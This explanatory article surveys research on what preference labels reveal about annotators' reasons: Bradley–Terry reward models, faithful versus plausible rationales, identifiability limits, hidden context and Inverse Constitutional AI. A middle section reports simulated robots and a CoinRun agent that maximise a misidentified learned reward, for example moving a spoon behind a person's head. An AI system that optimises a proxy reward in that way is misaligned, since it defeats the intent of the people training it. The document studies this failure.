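# Identifying the reasons behind AI feedback and preference labels

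## What does a preference label record, and what counts as its reason?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or computer program judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect very large numbers of these labels and use them to train and rank models. A label doesn't include the reason for the choice, and whether anyone can work out that reason afterwards is an open research question.

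An invented case shows the difficulty. Someone asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and two answers come back.

- Answer A: "Up to one week. Keep them in a covered container, and throw away any that have sat out of the fridge for more than two hours."
- Answer B: "They keep for about three weeks."

When an annotator (a person who gives preference labels) picks answer A over answer B, the dataset gains one row with the question, A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one.

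The annotator may have picked A because it is correct, since a week is the standard food-safety advice and three weeks is far too long. But A is also longer, at 26 words to B's six, which may have made it look more helpful at a glance. Or the annotator may have had no idea how long eggs keep and liked the warning about eggs left out of the fridge. Any of these reasons would have produced the same row. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

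### Where labels come from and where they go

Many labels come from paid annotators, who compare answers under written instructions and often under time pressure. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that developers turned to AI feedback partly because human labeling is expensive. In AI feedback, a language model, called an AI judge, reads the two answers and gives the verdict. They trace the practice to a 2022 project in which a language model supplied the labels for harmlessness and people supplied the labels for helpfulness.

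Members of the public also give labels without pay. On the comparison site Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast afterwards do not count towards the rankings.

Labels are used for rankings and for training, and training takes two main forms. A developer can fit a reward model, which learns from the labels to score any answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Or the developer can use the labels to adjust the chatbot directly, so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO).

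These uses can feed into one another. LMArena's 2024 experiment *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* had nine popular reward models each pick a preferred answer to each of 8,000 prompts, from a pool of 128,000 answers. The researchers used each reward model's picks as DPO labels to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The public then cast 12,190 votes on the results. If a reward model had learned to favour length from its own training labels, it could have passed that preference on to the copy trained on its picks, without any person in this experiment choosing an answer for its length.

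Arena's *autoeval scores* describes a reward model, trained on millions of human votes, whose own votes the company now uses to rank new models within an hour of release. For models released after April 2026, this ranking correlated with the live human ranking at more than 0.98. Arena can therefore predict which model its visitors will favour overall without knowing why. It acknowledges on the same page that in long conversations it is difficult to isolate which behaviour drove a vote, and that a tie may mean two good answers or two bad ones.

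### The usual mathematics

Reward models and leaderboards mostly rest on the same assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is the probability that the label goes to A. The function r scores each answer to the prompt or, on a leaderboard, each competing model. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A 2-point lead for A gives about 0.88, so roughly one label in eight still goes to the lower-scoring answer.

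To train a reward model, a developer looks for the scoring function r that makes the observed labels most probable. Each label adds a penalty of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the penalty.

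The formula also assumes that each answer has a single score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that labels from people and AI systems need not come from such scores. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern, and training produces the closest approximation the formula allows.

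Even where the formula fits perfectly, r is a single number that very different considerations can produce. Suppose one annotator gives an answer 2 points for being right, another gives 0.1 points per word, and a third gives 2 points for any safety advice. Answer A is right, contains safety advice and is 20 words longer than answer B, which is wrong and contains no safety advice. A then leads by 2 points on all three scales, and each annotator prefers it with probability 0.88.

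### Four things that people call "the reason"

The operative reason is the consideration that produced the choice, so changing it would change the choice. Shortening answer A to its first sentence, "Up to one week," leaves it with four words to B's six. An annotator who chose A because it was longer would then switch to B, while one who chose A because it was correct would stay with it.

The stated reason, which many papers call a rationale, is the explanation an annotator gives when asked. Researchers often collect it after the annotator has made the choice. In *DesignPref* (2025), a study of preferences in visual design, 13 designers each revisited 106 pairs, saw which design they had chosen earlier, and typed a short explanation, producing 1,378 explanations in all. They mentioned clean layout and readability most often. Because the designers could see their earlier choices, they may have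 composed explanations to suit them.

A recovered reason is an explanation of the annotator's choices that an analyst or a program infers from the labels and the answers.

Finally there is the consideration that would justify the choice. Philosophers have long kept this apart from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and which guide that person. A person can have plenty of the latter and none of the former. Another version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of Galahad, who pursues a pointless activity out of false beliefs: his own reasons explain what he does, and nothing justifies it. (An operative reason need not be a motivating reason in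 this sense. Length can sway an annotator who would never count it in an answer's favour.)

In the egg example, the fact that A is correct justifies the label whatever the annotator was thinking, but it may have played no part in the annotator's choice. A set of notes on "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" quotes its author, the philosopher Donald Davidson, making the general point that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. So a label can be right even when its operative reason is bad, and inspecting the label alone won't reveal this.

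The definition of an operative reason needs amending for cases where several considerations are each enough on their own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from public housing in the United States, where a family is barred from admission if it has assets above $100,000 or owns a suitable home. A language model correctly attributed one family's refusal to its assets, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be refused because of its home. Arunkumar tested 20 language models and collected 17,859 explanations that correctly named at least one complete reason. In 37 percent of these, the applicant would still have been refused after changing whatever the explanation cited.

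Annotators can be in the same position. An annotator who would have picked A for either its correctness or its safety advice alone will still pick it after an experimenter deletes the advice. The advice still counted in the original choice. In such cases the operative reason is the whole set of features that would each have been enough, and only changing all of them together can be relied on to change the choice.

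### Faithful and plausible

A stated or recovered reason is faithful if it matches the one that actually led to the label, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for explanations of what language-processing systems do, but it applies to annotators with little change.

Suppose the annotator picked A for its length but writes, "A gives the correct storage time." Anyone who checks this will find it true and accept the explanation, so it is plausible but unfaithful. Another annotator who also chose by length writes, "I took the one with more words." A supervisor would probably send that back as a poor reason, even though it is faithful.

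Asking people whether an explanation sounds right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people would not need the explanation if they already understood how the system reached its decision, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever its output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, but they would learn nothing about how the system had decided.

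AI judges make this more pressing, since they can produce a fluent reason for any verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this fluency to training on human writing, which teaches language models to give human-like answers and so makes their explanations of themselves plausible by default. Faithfulness is much harder to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed treating it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because the available tests are indirect and their results vary between tasks and models.

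### One choice and a rule for thousands

The reasons discussed so far each apply to a single label. Many researchers instead look for a rule that summarises a whole dataset, and that rule can differ completely from the reasons for individual labels.

A pattern that summarizes a set of preference labels well may not be the reason for any of them. Suppose annotators always chose the answer that was more accurate, more careful, or better explained. Such answers tend to be longer, so a program that searches a thousand of these labels for patterns may well find that "prefer the longer answer" reproduces most of them, even though none of the annotators cared about length. A summary can also miss a reason that decided every label. If half of a group always chooses the longer answer and the other half always chooses the shorter one, length will appear to make no difference across the whole set.

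Real rankings raise the same problem. When LMArena adjusted its leaderboard in 2024 for answer length and markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, the order of the models changed. Style and winning were therefore linked across the votes as a whole, but this does not show that any particular visitor chose an answer because of its bullet points. Some visitors may have liked the formatting, and others the content that happened to come with it.

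In this field, a constitution is a list of plain-language principles, such as "select the more polite answer", proposed to explain a set of labels. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) doubt that one stable rule usually lies behind such data. They describe the reasons for a choice as implicit, dependent on context and sometimes conflicting. They also report that different extraction methods can yield constitutions that reproduce the labels equally well but differ substantially in content. Reproducing the labels is therefore not enough to show that the annotators had a constitution's principles in mind.

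### Why the reason matters

The reason behind a label matters because developers apply the trained model to new prompts, where two reasons that implied the same label for every collected pair can imply different ones. Reproducing the labels already collected would not require knowing the reason.

Suppose the next question is how long raw chicken keeps in the fridge. Answer C is "One or two days," which is right. Answer D is "About ten days. Keep it in a sealed container on the bottom shelf, and wash your hands well with soap after you touch it." That is dangerous advice in 24 words, 20 more than C. The three ways of scoring from the egg example now give:

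| What earns points | P(A preferred to B), eggs | P(C preferred to D), chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Being correct (2 points) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Length (0.1 points per word) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Safety advice (2 points) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A reward model that had learned to score answers by length from pairs like the one about eggs would give the higher score to the answer that could make someone ill. Length and safety advice still produce the same numbers on both pairs, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

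Something similar happens with real reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's language model Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The researchers had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

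The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts of this sort. When the prompt asked for something good, models that started from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those that started from Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical labels and settings, and the difference appeared again. One-word replies about the greatest thing ever are presumably rare in preference data, so the labels left the ranking of these words open, and the starting model determined it.

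## Can labels alone settle which reason produced them?

Labels alone usually can't settle which reason produced them. A reason is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible reason, and preference labels often leave several. Some of the differences between those remaining reasons are harmless, but others determine whether a model has learned to be right or to be long-winded.

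### What no comparison reveals

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, a developer can add a different amount to the scores for every prompt without changing any predicted preference. If x is the prompt and f is any function of the prompt, then

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their labels provide no information about f. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants the best answer to each prompt, but it makes comparing scores across prompts unreliable, for example when someone filters a dataset to keep only answers that score above 3.

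Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else comparisons leave undetermined. They studied trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as a robot's movements. Each step earns a reward, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards, though later ones may count for less. They assumed unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

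If annotators compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, down to single steps, the labels determine the reward of every step that can occur. Steps that can't occur in the training environment could still have any reward. If annotators compare only complete trajectories, more reward functions fit the labels. For example, a robot might earn 3 points for picking up a cup and lose them when it puts the cup down or finishes. Ignoring discounting, these points cancel over the whole trajectory, so nobody can tell from the labels whether the annotator cared about the cup. The general version of this change, called potential shaping, gives each situation s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a complete trajectory, everything cancels except the value of the starting situation, so no comparison changes if that value is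 the same for every trajectory. A conversation is also a trajectory, so votes on whole conversations leave the rewards of individual turns undetermined in the same way.

Annotators who make mistakes can be more informative than annotators who don't. Someone who always picks the higher-scoring answer gives the same label whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 5. An annotator whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula picks it about 52 percent of the time in the first case and about 99 percent in the second, so the percentages show how large each lead is. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the lead this way depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes, and on having enough labels to measure the percentage for every pair.

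### Three ways to miss the best behaviour

Much research on learning from comparisons assumes that an annotator who watches two short clips of behaviour prefers the one with the larger partial return, which is the total reward within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that under this assumption even unlimited labels can fail to show which behaviour is best, and gives three cases where this happens.

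Labels can be ambiguous even when annotators make no mistakes. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option worth 0 points and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. Annotators who compare the outcomes rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. They would give the same labels if the win were worth 9. But the gamble is worth 0.5 points on average with a prize of 11 and −0.5 with a prize of 9, so these labels can't determine whether the agent should gamble.

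Another ambiguity arises in tasks that can end sooner or later. A robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal should hurry. If it gained 1 point per step instead, it should avoid the goal forever. Switching from the first reward to the second adds 2 points per step, and since both clips in a pair have the same number of steps, the difference between their totals stays the same.

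In the remaining case, each clip is a single step, as is usual in language model training. The labels then contain no information about the discount factor, even though the best behaviour can depend on it.

Knox and colleagues think annotators instead judge clips by regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Suppose one clip shows a fast car heading for a brick wall, and another shows the car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before anything bad happens, but the second has the lower regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret identify the best behaviour. Regret also predicted people's labels better than partial return did in a delivery game whose rewards the researchers had set. The regret account assumes that annotators can recognise good play, which is less likely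 where they lack expertise.

### Two reasons that always point the same way

A more ordinary problem arises when two properties of answers occur together. Suppose annotators score answers like this:

score = w1 · accuracy + w2 · length

In every pair, the more accurate answer is also longer, by one unit of each. Its lead is therefore w1 + w2. If annotators prefer it 73 percent of the time, then w1 + w2 is about 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The labels contain nothing else about the weights, so all of these fit equally well:

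| Weights (w1, w2) | Accurate answer one unit longer | Accurate answer one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only accuracy counts | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1): only length counts | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5): both count equally | 73% | 50% |

The percentages are the predicted chance that an annotator picks the accurate answer. A million more pairs of the old kind would only measure w1 + w2 more precisely. Pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter measure w1 − w2, and the two results together determine both weights. A hundred of these new pairs would usually be enough to tell which row of the table is right. Annotators should pick the accurate answer in about 73, 27 or 50 of them, depending on the row, and chance will rarely change those counts by more than ten.

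In most real datasets a few pairs break the pattern, which makes the weights identifiable in principle but possibly very hard to estimate. If the accurate answer is shorter in one pair out of a hundred, 1,000 labels include only ten such pairs. The analyst then has to distinguish an expected seven wins from an expected five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Even with many pairs of the new kind, researchers can distinguish only between the reasons included in the formula. If accurate answers also sound more confident, an apparent preference for accuracy might be a preference for confidence. Researchers have to think of confidence as a possible reason before they can build pairs that test for it. The same limit applies to any attempt to predict labels from measured features of the answers.

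### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in which a learner fitted the labels but still learned the wrong reason for them. They simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated the labels from a predefined true reward for each task, so they knew the reason behind every label, which nobody does with human annotators.

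They trained reward models on 52,326 labelled pairs, then trained a controller for each robot to maximize the learned reward. For comparison, they trained other controllers on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out labels predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

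In most of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving further towards the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward something like the second, and the controller carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. This behaviour earned an average of 277 points under the learned reward, while proper feeding earned 124. The fault therefore lay in the reward, since the controller had successfully maximised the reward it was given.

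The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, but its performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed inputs that played no part in the true reward, such as the speed of the joints. They could choose which inputs to remove because they already knew the true reward. Throughout, accuracy on held-out labels was a poor guide to how well the controllers would perform. Some reward models predicted more than 99 percent of those labels correctly and still produced bad controllers.

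Training a controller on the learned reward makes the problem worse, because the controller seeks a high score and ends up in situations that the labelled examples barely covered. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. It describes a similar failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right and a trained agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The agent receives the real reward during training, so the same confusion can arise without any preference labels.

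These were small simulated tasks with artificial labels, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often chatbots go wrong. The results still show that a reward model can predict nearly all held-out labels without learning the reason behind them, as long as the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs.

### Disagreement that looks like indifference

The accuracy-and-length example assumed that all annotators had the same preferences. Suppose instead that half of them always want brevity and half always want detail. They will choose the brief answer 50 percent of the time, as would a group of indifferent annotators choosing at random. With only one label per person, the two datasets would be indistinguishable, yet a length setting would satisfy the divided group and be of no use to the indifferent one.

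Repeated labels from the same person can separate the two explanations. If each annotator labels ten such pairs, annotators with different but stable preferences will each choose the same way all ten times, which someone choosing at random would do about once in 500 attempts. This requires the dataset to record who gave each label, and it fails if each person's preference changes with the situation. An annotator who wants brief answers on a phone and detailed ones at a desk will seem to choose at random unless the dataset also records the device.

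The same problem affects lopsided results. A 73 percent preference for answer A may mean that everyone leans towards it, or that 73 percent of people always choose it and the rest never do. Bradley–Terry training gives A the same 1-point lead in reward in both cases. So the percentages measure how strongly people prefer an answer only if the minority labels are mistakes.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

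Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning it then benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but 80 percent of the labels favour leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 1 point each, mentioning the grant would leave users 0.6 points worse off on average, and the labels would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method limited to comparisons like these can always recover the average benefit, however many comparisons it uses.

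They also point out that the Borda count can reward dishonesty. An annotator may get a result they like better by misreporting a preference, and the label then reflects a tactic rather than their real preference.

As a remedy, they propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. From these ranges they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the labels mark the more helpful and honest answer and half mark the more harmless one. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model was not given the instruction behind each label. A low r² is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause,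 because divided annotators, mixed instructions and erratic choices can all lower it.

Mixing the two kinds of label also affected safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. This happened 52.4 percent of the time after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7 percent after training on harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent after training on both. One version of their method lowered the rate for training on both to 13.4 percent when they used a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range. It correctly predicted 66.2 percent of held-out helpfulness labels, compared with 68.2 percent for standard training.

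### Enough reasons will explain anything

If annotators are divided, an analyst may want to explain their labels by several reasons instead of one. In economics, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study this kind of explanation in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They imagine an observer who knows what someone chose from every subset of a collection of options and looks for a single ranking that explains all the choices.

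Sometimes no single ranking of the answers can explain an annotator's choices. Suppose an annotator picks the medium-length answer when offered a short, a medium and a long one, but picks the short answer when the long one is unavailable. A single ranking would have to put medium above short to explain the first choice and short above medium to explain the second. These choices violate Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, the condition that removing an option the person didn't choose should not change their choice.

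Kalai and colleagues therefore allow several rankings and require only that each choice be the best available option under at least one of them. They then look for the fewest rankings that can explain all the choices, and show how large that number can get in the worst case.

Finding the smallest number of rankings that explain the labels matters because an unlimited number can explain any labels. Even two rankings are too many for preference labels, which compare two answers at a time. "Longer is better" and "shorter is better" together explain every possible label on answers of different lengths, including labels produced by coin tosses. A constitution with opposing principles has the same weakness unless it also specifies which principle applies to which pair.

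*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies a related approach, in which a person combines several scoring functions to make each choice. It shows that, under one added assumption, five "reasons" for every "mistake" are generally enough to explain the person's choices, so a very inconsistent annotator might need a very long list of reasons.

### Beliefs, values and mistakes

In the boiled-egg example, an annotator who picks answer B, "They keep for about three weeks," may want short answers, or may want correct answers and believe that eggs keep for three weeks. A label doesn't record the annotator's values or beliefs, and the choice depends on both.

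Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study people's beliefs about the system being trained. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training through a reward model.) In their example, a car can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long route away from it. An annotator who trusts the car's driving may prefer the short route. Another who expects the car to swerve will prefer the long one, even if both annotators care equally about speed and safety.

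One experiment tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. One group of participants first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The people who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than the people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015).

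The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This is the chance that a random member of one group favours caution more than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only 138 of the 259 participants, 46 per group, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence.

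It is also hard to be sure that the video changed only beliefs, because watching a crash might change people's values by making them more cautious about driving in general. Straight after the video, participants wrote about which skills the car should learn, and those who had seen the crash were more negative about its abilities. This supports the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out a change in values.

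Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they pick the planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour.

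An annotator who always picks the accurate answer may value accuracy and choose well. The same labels could also come from an annotator who values inaccuracy but mistakenly picks the opposite every time, or from one who wants nothing and picks accurate answers by reflex.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R), and find that it doesn't help. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so "wants accuracy and chooses well" and "wants inaccuracy and gets it backwards" are about equally simple. The reflex explanation is among the simplest of all, since the program needs little beyond the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates, which takes far more information.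 (They argue for this last claim rather than prove it, and the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.)

Few people would believe that annotators secretly want inaccurate answers, but rejecting the idea requires an assumption about people that doesn't come from observing their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and conclude that people must share many such assumptions.

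Length is a harder case because annotators who favour longer answers may like having more to read, or they may want accuracy and take length as a sign of it. Length is the operative reason either way, since shortening the answer would change the choice. A developer who knew this still wouldn't know whether the annotators would want a chatbot that writes long answers.

### Collecting labels that narrow the possibilities

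A developer who wants to recover reasons can prepare for these problems before collecting labels. Suppose the budget is 10,000 labels and the question is still accuracy against length. The developer could make the accurate answer longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, so that the two weights can be estimated separately. Collecting 100 labels from each of 100 known annotators, instead of one from each of 10,000 strangers, would show whether annotators disagree with one another or choose at random. If each annotator saw ten of the pairs again a week later, with the two answers in the opposite order, the developer could also measure how often people contradict themselves. Asking annotators separately which answer is correct would show who had picked the wrong one because of a false belief.

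The pairs also need to cover the behaviour the trained model will produce. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage and repeated rounds of feedback, so that annotators can reject behaviour the original examples never included. For the feeding robot, that would mean labelling some clips in which the spoon goes behind the head.

Other kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity in labels. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources does so whenever each contains information that the other lacks. Within a single environment, most of the sources they examined leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest gathering data from several environments. Without that variety, the ambiguity remains, and the learning algorithm's own tendencies resolve it. This seems to have happened with the one-word replies about the greatest thing ever, where the starting model determined whether "Love" or "Freedom"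 scored highest.

Labels alone can't settle which reason produced them, so we also need assumptions about how people choose, and a wrong assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat this problem as separate from ambiguity and doubt that either can be fully eliminated outside very narrow settings. But they cite experiments by other researchers in which more accurate models of human choice led to smaller errors about the underlying reward.

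Some useful assumptions are modest. For example, a developer might assume that people judge answers better when they have time to check the facts. If annotators stopped favouring longer answers once they had that time, the developer could reasonably treat their earlier preference for length as a mistake.

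## How are written principles extracted from preference labels?

Most existing preference datasets weren't planned with these checks in mind, so a researcher who wants to know what one of them rewards has only the answers and the labels, often far more than a person can read. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) uses a language model to read them and write principles that fit the labels. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a model judges answers by them.

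Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. They want a list short enough for a person to read, from which a language model can work out the labels again when it sees the answers. In symbols, they look for the constitution c that

maximises agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M gives when prompted to follow c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, and |c| is the number of principles in c. Agreement on held-out pairs is called reconstruction accuracy. The limit n on the number of principles, usually five in these experiments, matters because enough principles could reproduce any labels.

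The formula also includes the model M, which acts as the executor, so the best constitution can differ between executors.

### One principle through the five steps

In the generation step, a language model receives one pair of answers at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. Findeis and colleagues normally use two prompts. In one, they ask for likely rules. In the other, they tell the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers, whether or not that is true, and ask for rules that select something bad. They found it hard to get both kinds of rule from a single prompt.

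This process produced the principle "Select the response that provides a numbered list format." Another was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Its critical wording may well come from the second prompt, since an annotator who liked long answers probably wouldn't describe them that way.

The model proposes principles for each pair separately, so many are near-duplicates. In the clustering step, a second model turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm groups principles with similar embeddings. The numbered-list principle would probably share a cluster with any other principle about numbered steps. In the subsampling step, the program picks one principle at random from each cluster and drops the rest.

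In the testing step, a language model reads each pair without its label and decides which answer each surviving principle favours, if the principle applies. The program then compares these decisions with the labels. Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidates on 1,000 pairs, chose some that looked like undesirable biases, and tested those again on about 13,000 pairs. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages they give for AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each labelled by four people, and for 5,115 votes from Arena.

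| Dataset | Principle | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Numbered list | 79 | 58 | 21 | 37 |
| AlpacaEval | Overly lengthy | 521 | 272 | 249 | 23 |
| Arena | Numbered list | 2,327 | 1,450 | 877 | 573 |
| Arena | Overly lengthy | 4,967 | 2,836 | 2,131 | 705 |

Findeis and colleagues stopped there in this study, but in a full run the filtering step ranks principles by the last column and keeps the top n. The numbered-list principle would rank above the length principle on AlpacaEval and below it on Arena, although it is right more often on both. By default, the program also leaves out of the constitution any principle that applies to less than 10 percent of the pairs, even if it is right every time it applies. The numbered-list principle narrowly passes this test on AlpacaEval, where it applies to 12 percent of pairs.

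Most of the accuracy in reconstructing preference labels comes from testing and filtering the principles. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these steps with a random choice among the clustered principles, accuracy fell on all four datasets they tried, in one case from 84 percent to 31 percent.

### Planted principles

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right principles by using labels whose reasons they already knew. They built three datasets of 30 pairs each. In each dataset, they chose three principles and labelled ten pairs according to each one. In one dataset, the labels favoured stories about cats over stories about dogs, one T-shirt colour over another, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In another, they favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third dataset reversed those labels to favour false, useless and rude answers.

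They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reproduce the labels with and without the constitutions it had generated. These are averages over six runs:

| Planted preference | Without constitution | With constitution | Without constitution, verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, colour, lemon | 38% | 87% | 62% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| False, useless, rude | 0% | 84% | 100% |

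The wording of the principles often came close to what the researchers had planted. The best constitution for the first dataset selected the response that "features a cat instead of a dog" and the one that emphasised lemon ice cream. (Findeis and colleagues describe the colour rule as green over blue, but the constitutions they recovered favour blue, so the description is probably a slip.)

Some principles were unrelated to the planted ones. A middling constitution from the same dataset also favoured "a humorous pet-owner interaction", although the researchers had requested a funny story for both the cats and the dogs. Unrelated and duplicate principles take up places in the list, which may be why three principles weren't enough to recover the three planted ones. Constitutions with one, three, five and ten principles reproduced 52, 75, 87 and 90 percent of the labels, respectively.

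The test was easy because the pairs differed in obvious ways and the researchers scored each constitution on the same 30 pairs used to generate it.

### Why the flipped labels tell more

Labels from real annotators raise a different problem, because language models have already learned what people tend to like. Findeis and colleagues used 65 AlpacaEval pairs to write a constitution and 65 others to test it. GPT-4o reproduced 73 percent of the test labels without a constitution and 68 percent with one. A judge that ignored its constitution would have done well on this test, so a good score on ordinary labels is poor evidence that the principles are right.

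They therefore flipped every label, so that the labels favored the responses people had rejected. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched only 27 percent of the flipped labels, because its own preferences usually agreed with the original ones. Any improvement had to come from the constitution, which raised its score to 66 percent. In a larger version with 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for testing it, GPT-4o scored 61 percent with the constitution and 34 percent without.

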